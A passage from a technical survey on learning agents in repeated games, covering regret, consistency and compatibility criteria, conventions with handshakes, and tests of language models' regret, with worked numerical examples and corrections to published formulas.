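Counting only the last tenth of each match leaves out the payoffs lost during training. This matters little for two programs that can play 200,000 rounds in seconds, but a person who met an agent once a day would need almost 55 years to play even 20,000. Powers and Shoham also list five restrictions on their method: it assumes one partner, a single repeated game, agents who care only about their long-run average payoff, perfectly visible actions, and an agent that knows both sides' payoffs from the start. The last is hard to satisfy with human partners, because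 the agent usually has to guess their payoffs.

### Learners outside one another's classes

Suppose one company deploys Manipulator and another deploys AWESOME. AWESOME keeps changing its strategy based on ever longer epochs, so it falls outside Manipulator's class of partners, who remember only $k$ rounds. Manipulator isn't stationary, so it falls outside AWESOME's class too. The compatibility threshold doesn't apply because the two aren't copies of the same algorithm. In the coordination game, Manipulator is guaranteed only its security value of 0.5, which it could get by tossing a coin in every round, and AWESOME isn't guaranteed even that. The two may well coordinate in practice, but none of the theorems guarantees it.

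Allowing a longer memory doesn't solve the problem. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that an agent that already knows the strategy of a partner who remembers $k$ rounds can play a best response while remembering only $k$ rounds itself. It would then belong to the same class as its partner. But an agent that has to find out which strategy it faces must keep track of what it has learned. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that when the partner's strategy is drawn at random from several with limited memory, the best response in general changes over time and doesn't fit into any finite memory, so playing it puts the learning agent outside its partner's class.

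A designer could instead name a class of learners, such as those that choose their actions based only on how often the agent has used each of its own, as in fictitious play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives an exact method for finding the most profitable sequence of moves against any such learner. Its running time is on the order of $k_A^2 k_B T^{k_A}$, where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of actions of the agent and the learner, and $T$ is the number of rounds. With two actions each and 1,000 rounds, that is about eight million steps, which is easy for a computer. But the method requires the learner's exact rule, which another company is unlikely to publish.

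Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, address the concern about partners outside the target class. They argue that cooperating will often be the best strategy for an agent designed to do well against theirs, and that the security value limits the damage in competitive games. Their own analysis shows that the first claim is doubtful in Chicken. An agent that guarantees its security value must yield to a partner who always dares, because yielding earns 1 and daring earns 0. Anyone who knows this can dare forever and earn 4 a round. They conclude that no two algorithms with the safety guarantee can be in equilibrium with each other in repeated Chicken, since at least one side would gain by switching to constant daring.

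### Recognising a copy

The 2007 paper also extends the criteria to any number of players and strengthens the self-play requirement for two-player games. The 2004 version required copies of the algorithm to reach an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among the game's equilibria, but the outcome must now be Pareto-efficient among all outcomes of the game. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore no longer meets the requirement.

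To meet this standard, Powers and colleagues have the agents identify themselves through a pattern of moves. Each copy plays one action for a fixed number of rounds, then a different action for the same number. A stationary partner is very unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. Agents that recognise one another agree on a repeating sequence of moves that maximises their total payoff while giving each at least its security value, then check that everyone follows it. In self-play on two-player games, the version for stationary partners averaged 0.496, against 0.400 for the next best algorithm. With four players, the averages were 0.559 and 0.340.

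Agents can run different programs and still take part, as long as they follow the protocol. Two companies could therefore get the guarantee for their agents by agreeing on a handshake and on how to choose the sequence. Because they must agree before the agents meet, this doesn't help with a partner unfamiliar with the protocol.

Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, removed the need to know exactly how many past rounds the partner remembers. Their algorithm, CMLeS, needs only an upper limit, $K_{\max}$. It builds a model of the partner for each memory length up to that limit and uses the one with the shortest memory whose predictions the longer ones don't noticeably improve. The amount of exploration then depends mainly on the partner's true memory length, $K$. For example, if each player has two actions, with $K_{\max} = 10$ and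 $K = 1$, the agent has to explore 4 histories thoroughly instead of about a million.

CMLeS recognises copies of itself by playing sequences that a partner with limited memory can't reliably match. The agent first plays some action $K_{\max}+1$ times in a row. On a later occasion, it plays the same action $K_{\max}$ times and then a different one. Its copies do the same. A partner that remembers at most $K_{\max}$ rounds sees the same recent history before the last move on both occasions, so it can't deliberately repeat the action once and change it the other time. It can pass only by randomising, and further tests eventually detect this.

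In one experiment, CMLeS's learning component played a three-player prisoner's dilemma with two partners who defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. With the memory limit set at ten rounds, there were $8^{10}$ possible histories, or about a billion. The program found the right memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by 20,000, while AWESOME and the 2007 algorithm for partners with limited memory did much worse. For this result, Chakraborty and Stone had the program accept its estimate for a history after 20 visits, because the number their proof requires was too high to be practical.

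CMLeS sets a weaker requirement for play between copies than the 2007 criteria do. The copies only have to converge to some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which they pick at random if there are several. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, and in the coordination game they could end up choosing their actions by coin toss.

Chakraborty and Stone defend the focus on limited memory partly by noting that all real agents, including computers, have finite memory. But a partner with finite memory can still respond to events from before the last $k$ rounds. With a single bit, a program can record whether the agent cooperated in the first round and act on it more than $k$ rounds later. Against such a partner, CMLeS guarantees only the security value. Chakraborty and Stone ask whether it could instead guarantee low regret against every partner, and suggest that someone should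 prove it can't if that is the case.

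## Individual rationality as low regret

Against a partner such as tit-for-tat, an agent has to choose between playing a best response and keeping its external regret low. Manipulator and CMLeS are designed to play a best response. Loftin and colleagues instead require low regret against every possible partner. They call this requirement consistency, and it is the first half of their model of a socially intelligent agent. The second half, compatibility, concerns how well such agents do with one another.

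### Consistency

The payoffs $u(a,b)$ are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the game lasts $T$ rounds. As before, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the agent and its partner in round $t$. The agent's external regret, $R^{\text{ext}}$, is how far its payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.

An agent is $(\delta,\varepsilon,T)$-adversarially consistent if, for all the payoffs it might have and all partners it might meet,

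$$\frac{1}{T}R^{\text{ext}} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the regret per round that we tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance that the agent exceeds that limit through bad luck. "Adversarial" means the guarantee holds even against a partner who knows the agent's algorithm and wants it to fail.

The long-run version dates from the 1950s, when James Hannan showed that a player can ensure that average regret almost surely ends up at zero or below, whatever the other player does (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012, *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*). Game theorists call this property Hannan consistency. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) note in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents* that people often see it as a minimal requirement for rationality.

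Consistency implies two of the guarantees that Powers and Shoham asked for. If the partner is stationary, the best single action is a best response, so a consistent agent does nearly as well as a best response in a long game. Against any other partner, the best single action in hindsight earns at least the security value, so a consistent agent earns at least the security value minus $\varepsilon$.

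### Multiplicative weights

No deterministic agent can be consistent, because an opponent who can predict each move can make that move the wrong one, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. In the coordination game, the partner can play B whenever the agent is about to play A, and A whenever it is about to play B, so the agent earns nothing. But the partner must have played one of the two actions in at least half the rounds, so the agent could have earned at least 0.5 per round by always playing that action.

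Multiplicative weights avoids this by randomising. The agent keeps a score for each of its $N$ actions, equal to what that action would have earned against the partner's moves so far. In round $t$ it plays action $k$ with a probability proportional to the weight

$$w_k = \exp\!\left(\eta\sum_{r<t}u(k,b_r)\right), \qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}.$$

For the coordination game over 1,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.074. If the partner has played A in 60 of the first 100 rounds, A's weight is about 4.4 times B's, and the agent plays A with probability 0.82. Fictitious play would choose A with certainty, which makes it easy to exploit.

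To see why this keeps regret low, follow the sum of all the weights. It starts at $N$, because every action has a weight of 1. If the agent expects to earn $m_t$ in round $t$, given its probabilities and the partner's move, a standard inequality for bounded payoffs (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most $\exp(\eta m_t+\eta^2/8)$. At the end, the sum is at least as large as the weight of the best action alone. Let $B_T$ be the total that the best action would have earned, and $M$ the sum of the $m_t$. Taking logarithms gives

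$$\eta B_T \le \ln N+\eta M+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B_T-M \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term on the right is large when the agent learns too slowly, and the second is large when it overreacts to recent moves. The value of $\eta$ above makes them equal. Expected regret over the whole game is then at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, or $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ per round.

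| Actions | Rounds | Expected regret per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.048 |

Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Extra actions cost little, since going from three to a hundred only doubles it.

The bound holds on average over the agent's random choices, so regret in a single run may exceed it. Loftin and colleagues allow for this by adding $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2T)}$, which is 0.039 for $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 rounds. An agent with three actions is then $(0.05,\,0.063,\,1000)$-consistent, and most of the 0.063 comes from the added term.

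The agent needs to know its own payoffs and see its partner's moves, but it doesn't need to know what its partner wants. If it sees only the payoff of the action it took, it has to spend some rounds exploring. Hartline reports a bound of $2.63\sqrt{N\ln N/T}$ for that case, or about 0.15 for three actions and 1,000 rounds, which is more than six times the bound for an agent that sees its partner's moves.

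### Stochastic consistency

Loftin and colleagues doubt that most real agents, people included, run an algorithm like this. They find it more realistic that an agent builds a picture of its partner from past moves and does what is best if the picture is right. Fictitious play is the simplest way to do so, and they use it as a second benchmark. Let $f_t$ be the action that fictitious play would choose in round $t$ after seeing the partner's earlier moves. If several actions tie, $u(f_t,b_t)$ is the average of their payoffs. Stochastic regret is

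$$R^{\text{sto}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(f_t,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

An agent is $(\delta,\varepsilon,T)$-stochastically consistent if, against every partner, $R^{\text{sto}}/T$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. An agent that uses fictitious play meets this standard automatically, apart from chance in how it breaks ties.

The standard is weaker because some partners defeat fictitious play. In the coordination game, a partner only has to alternate between A and B:

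| Round | Partner plays | Fictitious play chooses | Its expected payoff | Best action's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Coin toss | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A | Coin toss | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | B | A | 0 | 2 |

After every odd round A is ahead, so the agent plays A just as the partner moves to B. After every even round the two are tied. The agent averages 0.25, while either action alone would have earned 0.5, so its external regret is 0.25 a round however long the game lasts. Its expected stochastic regret is zero, because that measure doesn't count losses that fictitious play would also have suffered.

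The partner need not be hostile. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a game in which two players want to choose the same action but prefer different ones. If both choose L, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets $\sqrt2$. If both choose R, the row player gets $\sqrt2$ and the column player gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. If both use fictitious play and fail to match in the first round, they always switch in the same round and so never match. Each could have averaged at least 0.59 by never switching, yet neither has any stochastic regret.

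They also prove that the problem disappears in continuous time, where a player can switch as soon as another action takes the lead. Fictitious play then has no regret in the long run against any opponent. In the discrete game, the regret comes from having to commit to the leading action for a whole round.

Stochastic regret can never exceed external regret. Let $B_t$ be the best action's running total after $t$ rounds, with $B_0=0$. In round $t$, fictitious play chooses an action $f_t$ whose total so far is $B_{t-1}$. Once the partner has moved, that action's total is $B_{t-1}+u(f_t,b_t)$, which can't be more than the new best total $B_t$. Hence

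$$u(f_t,b_t)\le B_t-B_{t-1}.$$

If several actions tie for the lead, the inequality holds for each of them, and so for their average. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate totals cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(f_t,b_t)\le B_T-B_0=B_T.$$

Fictitious play therefore never earns more on average than the best single action in hindsight. Subtracting the agent's own payoff from both sides gives $R^{\text{sto}}\le R^{\text{ext}}$. In the table, the best total increases by 1, 0, 1 and 0, and fictitious play earns half of each increase.

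Every adversarially consistent agent is therefore also stochastically consistent, with the same $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and $T$. But some stochastically consistent agents are not adversarially consistent, as the example of the alternating partner shows.

### Regret in people

A designer can make an agent consistent by having it use the multiplicative weights algorithm. Whether its partners are consistent is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from online advertising auctions. Bidders in these auctions can learn from thousands of results, and researchers can work out what a different bid would have earned.

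Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, put 120 people into groups of five and had the members of each group bid against each other for five advertising positions. Each group played 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value per click, from 21 to 45 coins. They varied the payment rule and told only some players their value, leaving the rest to infer it from their results.

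They measured regret over the second half of the session, as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. It came to between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on the rules. The average hides a large difference between players:

| Players | Regret as a share of the best fixed bid's earnings |
|---|---|
| Highest value per click | Under 6% |
| Lowest value per click | Over 50% |

Players with low values could earn the most by accepting the poor positions, but many kept overbidding for the good ones. Nisan and Noti suspect that losing frustrated them. Since players got their values at random, education or ability can't explain the gap between those with low values and those with high values. The gap is smaller in money than in percentages, because players with low values had less to earn.

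Regret fell as the session went on, which fits the idea that people learn. But the players' bids never stabilized, and they changed them more often towards the end than at the start. Under one of the two payment rules, a bidder can in principle beat the best fixed bid by varying its bids at the right moments, but none of the 60 people who played under that rule did so.

Regret is harder to measure in real markets, because nobody outside the company knows what a click is worth to an advertiser. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing for a week. For each listing they estimated the value per click that would minimize the bidder's regret, so true regret could be higher. Even with these values, only about 30 per cent of an advertiser's listings had a regret close to zero or below it. Regret on the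 others was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues picked advertisers who changed their bids up to several times an hour, so the bidders were probably programs rather than people. They interpret the high regret as a sign that many of the programs were still learning.

*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applied the same approach to the property website Zillow. It found that the smallest plausible regret, compared with the bidder's value, was low for some bidders and high for many others.

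Commuting provides a different kind of test because people repeat the same trip for years. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data from sensors that 15,875 students in Singapore carried for up to four days. It compared each student's morning trip with the fastest one by a student who lived nearby, went to the same school, left at about the same time, and used the same mode of transport (car or public transport). Students who weren't the fastest took 6 minutes longer on average, with a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds, and a typical trip took around 29 minutes.

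This comparison uses the fastest trip in the group on each day, whereas external regret uses the best single route over all days. That makes it a harder standard, but it ignores any route that no student in the group took. Some of the loss also seems to last, because in about half of the groups that the researchers could follow over several days, the same student was fastest every time. The slower students may have cared about something else, such as cost or company.

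These figures suggest that people and bidding programs learn, but that their regret often stays at 10 per cent or more of what they could have earned. A designer who assumes consistent partners should therefore set $\varepsilon$ well above 0.02. None of the studies can confirm the assumption of consistency, because consistency requires low regret against every partner, and the studies measured regret only against the opponents that people happened to face.

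### Regret in language models

Researchers testing a language model can choose the opponent it faces. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* In each round, they showed the model the losses each action would have caused so far and asked it to assign a probability to each action. They told it to use this history but didn't say how, and they never mentioned regret.

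Their main question was whether regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret falls. They fitted the growth of regret to a power $T^{\beta}$, where any $\beta$ below 1 means that it does. Over 500 rounds with two actions, they compared GPT-4o with a tuned version of multiplicative weights:

| How losses changed over time | $\beta$ for GPT-4o | $\beta$ for multiplicative weights |
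|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian random | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Periodic | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The linear trend fits were not statistically significant. GPT-4o was learning slowly. At $\beta=0.85$, doubling the number of rounds reduces average regret by only about 10 per cent, compared with 24 per cent at $\beta=0.60$.

The models did better in repeated games with one another. Park and colleagues tested them on six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players. Their regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most of these games, and it was often lower than that of the standard algorithms.

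The researchers then looked for loss sequences that would make the models fail. An alternating sequence, like the partner who defeats fictitious play, didn't work because GPT-4 detected the pattern and predicted the next round. Two other sequences worked. In one, the bad action still alternated, but noise made the losses harder to predict. In the other, the action the model gave the higher probability always lost 10, and the other action lost nothing. An agent can keep its regret low against this opponent by giving the two actions nearly equal probability, as multiplicative weights does. In 20 runs of each sequence, the tests found no evidence that the average regret of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was falling. The models were therefore not consistent as defined, though they did well against most of the opponents they faced.

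The form of the prompt also mattered. On one patterned sequence, GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw the full history, but did much worse than them when it saw only each action's total loss. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) tests the same sensitivity in repeated traffic games by varying whether agents see the others' actions or only their own, and whether they see payoffs or regrets. A designer checking whether a partner built on a language model is consistent would have to know how its developer formats the history.

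Training can reduce regret. Park and colleagues trained small models directly to minimise it, and these did well on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, instead take a language model's own attempts at a decision problem, select those with the lowest regret, train the model on them, and repeat. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that training a very simple network on regret directly can produce a smoothed form of fictitious play, which favours the leading action without committing to it fully. It adjusts at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same dependence on $T$ as in multiplicative weights.

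GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their scores are poor evidence about the agents that companies deploy today. The method can still be used on newer models, though. Tests on random opponents aren't enough, because the failures appeared only when the researchers designed an opponent to cause them.

### What two consistent agents can reach

Suppose both agents are consistent and play each other for a long time. Their record of play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To define this, imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each player. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to a single action $a'$:

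$$\mathbb{E}\,[u(a,b)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,[u(a',b)]\quad\text{for every } a',$$

and likewise for the partner. Hartline shows that this is the same condition as having no external regret. Let the mediator pick one of the past rounds at random and recommend what each player did in it. Following the advice then earns a player's actual average, and ignoring it earns what a fixed action would have earned. The two inequalities are identical.

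Every Nash equilibrium of the stage game is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but so are many other patterns of play, and some of them give the agents low payoffs. In the coordination game, a partner always plays one of the two actions at least half the time, so two agents without regret must each average at least 0.5. They can average exactly 0.5 if each chooses by coin toss forever, although they could get 1 by always matching. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give a version in which matching on A pays each agent 2 and matching on B pays each 1. Two consistent agents may settle on B, because neither can gain by moving to A alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, having no regret excludes mutual cooperation.

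Low regret doesn't even rule out wasteful play. Suppose that in the ordinary coordination game each agent can also pay a pointless fee of 0.1 along with its move. Two agents alternate between A and B together and pay the fee every time, so each earns 0.9 a round. A fixed action without the fee would have matched only half the time and earned 0.5. Each agent's regret is therefore minus 0.4 a round, although each could have earned 1 by making the same moves without the fee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove more generally that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, comment that the guarantee can provide "the veneer of rational behavior but not the substance". Multiplicative weights would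 soon stop paying the fee, since the score of each action with the fee falls steadily behind the score of the same action without it, but other agents can meet the definition of consistency and keep paying.

A stricter measure, swap regret, does rule out the fee. Swap regret is how much an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first, for example by playing plain A whenever it played A with the fee. But two agents that always match on B in Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' game have no swap regret either, since if only one of them switched to A, it would earn nothing.

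## Rational learners that also cooperate with one another

Two agents without regret can match on B for a whole game even if matching on A would give each of them twice the payoff. Loftin and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, compatibility, which concerns the payoffs two agents get together. Its standard of cooperation has to be one that consistent agents can meet. This rules out mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent could have earned more by defecting. Nash equilibria of the stage game are suitable because if both agents play one in every round, any regret they have is due to luck. Loftin and colleagues therefore compare the agents' payoffs with those of the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria.

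### Compatibility

Two agents are $(\delta,\varepsilon,T)$-compatible if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the stage game has some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium $s$ such that

$$u_i(s)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_t,b_t)\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $u_i(s)$ is player $i$'s average payoff in the equilibrium, and the sum is what the player actually earned. Any Pareto-optimal equilibrium will do.

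The 2023 paper asks for this inequality to hold for either player, so one of the two is enough. In their 2025 paper, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ask for it to hold for both. The difference matters when the agents want different things. Suppose they can meet at three places, and get nothing if they miss each other:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
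| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Meeting at A and meeting at B are both Pareto-optimal equilibria. Meeting at C is also an equilibrium, but B is better for both agents. Two consistent agents may always meet at C, since neither gains by going elsewhere alone. They count as compatible under the 2023 wording, because the column player gets 0.2 at C and would get only 0.1 at A, but not under the 2025 wording, because for each Pareto-optimal equilibrium, at least one agent gets at least 0.3 less at C than it would there. The 2025 wording is stricter and closer to what people mean by cooperation, and the agents that Loftin and colleagues construct satisfy it.

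### The socially intelligent class

A set of agents is a socially intelligent class if every member is consistent and any two members are compatible, all with the same $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and $T$. A single agent is socially intelligent if it forms such a class by itself, meaning it is consistent and compatible with a copy of itself. Loftin and colleagues take the name from psychology but don't claim to capture what psychologists mean by it.

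Members of a class can be quite different. People who all drive on the right are compatible on the road, even if they would react differently to someone driving on the left. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* gives the example of a cautious employee who has to work with a colleague who values directness. If both belong to the same class, they should be able to learn what the other is like and adapt how they communicate.

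The definition doesn't require kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that always defect form a socially intelligent class. They never have any regret, and when they play each other they get exactly the payoffs of the game's only equilibrium.

### Follow the convention, but keep track of regret

Loftin and colleagues show that such agents exist by combining a convention with a consistent learner. For every game the agents might play, the convention specifies one Pareto-optimal equilibrium and each player's strategy in it. In Chicken, it might assign "dare" to the row player and "yield" to the column player. Both agents know the payoffs, the number of rounds and which player they are.

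The first version of the agent aims for low stochastic regret, which compares its payoff with what fictitious play would have earned against the same moves:

1. Before the game, the agent looks up the convention's equilibrium.
2. Before each round, it calculates its stochastic regret so far.
3. If this is below $\varepsilon T-1$, it plays its part in the equilibrium.
4. Once the regret reaches $\varepsilon T-1$, it uses fictitious play for the rest of the game, whatever its partner does.

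If the convention is for both agents to play A, the agent could detect a partner's deviation by watching for a B. But some conventions involve chance. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, and no single move can show that a partner has stopped doing so. Regret provides a test that works in both cases.

The agent is consistent because it switches to fictitious play while its total regret is still below $\varepsilon T$, which is possible because a single round adds at most 1. After the switch, fictitious play adds no regret except by chance when it breaks ties.

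Compatibility requires that two agents following the same convention rarely switch. In each round, the partner's past moves determine what fictitious play would choose. If the partner is playing its part in the equilibrium, that choice can't earn more on average than the agent's own part does. The agent's regret can therefore rise only by luck, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the convention involves no chance, regret can't rise and the agents never switch.

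In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the agent's regret varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 71. The agent switches when its regret reaches 592, which is more than eight standard deviations above the average.

Loftin and colleagues prove that the agent is stochastically $(\delta,\varepsilon,T)$-socially intelligent for

$$\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}+\frac{1}{T}.$$

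For $\delta=0.05$, this gives:

| Rounds | Square-root term | $\varepsilon$ | Regret at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.592 | 0.602 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 187 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 592 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 1,872 |

The guarantee is nearly useless at 100 rounds. In the coordination game, two agents that toss a coin in every round fall about 0.5 short of the equilibrium payoff, so even they would count as socially intelligent with $\varepsilon=0.6$. The guarantee becomes useful only after thousands of rounds.

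Part of the problem is that the proof first bounds the agent's external regret and then uses the fact that stochastic regret is never larger, which makes the result looser than necessary. The argument above applies directly to stochastic regret. It uses a sum that changes by at most 1 per step and doesn't rise on average, so by a standard inequality (Azuma–Hoeffding) the square-root term can be reduced to $\sqrt{(2/T)\ln(2/\delta)}$. That is 0.27 at 100 rounds and 0.027 at 10,000, less than half the published figures.

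### The version for external regret

For adversarial consistency, the agent follows the same convention but switches to multiplicative weights. Unlike fictitious play under the weaker measure, multiplicative weights can add regret after the switch. With $N$ actions, it can add up to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ on average, or about 59 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. The agent has to leave room for this, so it switches when its external regret passes

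$$\varepsilon_1T-\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}-1,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is its limit per round before allowing for luck in its own random choices. The regret from before and after the switch can simply be added up, because no single action can earn more over the whole game than the best action for the first part and the best action for the second part earn together.

With a misprint corrected, the theorem says that this agent is adversarially $(\delta,\varepsilon,T)$-socially intelligent for

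$$\varepsilon=\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}+\frac{1}{T}}_{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}} .$$

The first term keeps two followers of the convention from switching by accident. The second allows for the regret of multiplicative weights, the third accounts for the round in which the regret passes the limit, and the last accounts for randomness in the agent's own choices. With two actions and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.46 for 100 rounds and 0.045 for 10,000.

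The published version has three misprints that would mislead anyone who tried to program the agent or calculate its guarantee:

- The last term of $\varepsilon$ reads $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is the allowance for the whole game. At 10,000 rounds it equals 122, although no round can cost the agent more than 1. It has to be divided by $T$.
- The formula for updating the weights has a minus sign in front of the payoff, so the agent would come to prefer its worst actions. The minus sign is right when the formula uses losses, as it does in *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning. With payoffs, the sign must be a plus.
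- The learning rate reads $\sqrt{8\ln(N/T)}$, which is the square root of a negative number whenever there are more rounds than actions. It should be $\sqrt{8(\ln N)/T}$, as in the restatement of the same theorem in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025).

The 2024 paper by Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok and its 2025 version repeat all three.

The proof also has a small gap. To show that two followers rarely switch, it compares the agent with the best action against the partner's mixed strategy, but external regret uses the best action against the partner's actual moves. With more actions, it is more likely that one of them happened to do well against those moves. Correcting for this changes $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(2N/\delta)$ in the first term. In the example with two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.045 to 0.048, so the result still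 holds.

### A handshake for private preferences

So far, both agents have known what the other wants. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues drop this assumption and give each agent a private type that determines its payoffs. In their example, an experienced surgeon and an inexperienced one operate together, and each chooses how fast to work. They do best if both work cautiously, which gives each a payoff of 7. But if the experienced surgeon thinks her colleague is also experienced, she will work fast. Each then gets only 3 if the colleague works cautiously. If the colleague also works fast, the experienced surgeon gets 4 and the colleague gets 2.

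Agents can't use a convention that depends on both their types until they know each other's type. Members of the class therefore begin with a handshake, a sequence of $k$ moves by which each agent signals its type to its partner. With two actions, three moves can distinguish eight types. A handshake can also be an ordinary part of working together. Two surgeons might both start cautiously, and if one gradually speeds up over the first few operations while the other doesn't, each learns how experienced the other is.

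The agent now works as follows:

1. For $k$ rounds, it plays the moves that stand for its type.
2. If its partner's moves don't stand for any type, it switches to multiplicative weights for good.
3. Otherwise, it plays the convention's equilibrium for the two types and keeps track of its regret as before.
4. If its regret passes the limit, it switches to multiplicative weights for good.

The guarantee is the earlier one with $T-k$ in place of $T$, but the published $\varepsilon$ leaves out losses during the handshake. The agent can lose up to 1 in each of the $k$ handshake rounds, so $\varepsilon$ has to be larger by about $k/T$. For a handshake of ten rounds, the increase is 0.001 in a game of 10,000 rounds and 0.1 in a game of 100.

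The regret limit protects the agent from what Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call imposters, outsiders who copy the handshake and then stop cooperating, but not from a partner that lies about its type and then cooperates. Suppose two agents prefer different meeting places, and the convention sends them to the place preferred by whichever agent cares more. An agent that exaggerates how much it cares, and then goes to its preferred place, will always get the meeting place it wants. Its partner has no regret, because it would earn nothing by going to the other place alone. The construction assumes that members of the class report their types honestly, but the definition doesn't ensure that honesty is in their interest.

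### Two agents with opposite conventions

Suppose two companies build the first version of the agent for the coordination game, in which matching on A and matching on B both give a payoff of 1. One company chooses A as its convention and the other chooses B. Both agents are socially intelligent, since each is consistent and works perfectly with copies of itself.

When they meet in a game of 10,000 rounds, with $\delta=0.05$, they start by mismatching. Fictitious play would have tossed a coin in the first round and matched the partner in every later round, so each agent's regret grows by almost exactly 1 a round. The regret passes 592 after 593 rounds, and both agents switch to fictitious play in the same round.

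This doesn't help at first. The first agent has seen 593 B's, so it starts playing B. The second has seen 593 A's, so it starts playing A. They go on mismatching for another 593 rounds, until each has seen A and B equally often. Then both toss a coin. If the coins agree, the agents match for the rest of the game. If not, they mismatch twice and toss again. On average, this tossing adds two mismatched rounds.

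The learners have wasted about 1,186 rounds, or 12 per cent of the game. Each still meets its own guarantee, since its regret is within $\varepsilon=0.059$ a round. But each has earned about 0.12 a round less than the equilibrium payoff, which is twice the shortfall that compatibility allows.

In shorter games the loss is worse:

| Rounds in the game | Rounds before both switch | Mismatched rounds, about | Share of the game |
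|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 188 | 376 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 593 | 1,186 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1,873 | 3,746 | 4% |

In a game of 100 rounds, the agents switch after 60 rounds and would need 60 more to get back to a tie, so they never match.

Much of this loss comes from how long the agents wait before switching. With the tighter limit of 0.027, they would waste about 546 of the 10,000 rounds. If they switched at the first mismatch, they would usually be matching within a few rounds. But an agent that switches that easily can't use its convention in games like matching pennies, where two followers often have regret by chance.

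Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious play in coordination games*, show that in games like this one, players who remember the whole game almost surely end up coordinating, while players with limited memory may fail to coordinate with each other. Here coordination depends on the tie, because the coin tosses finally make the two agents behave differently.

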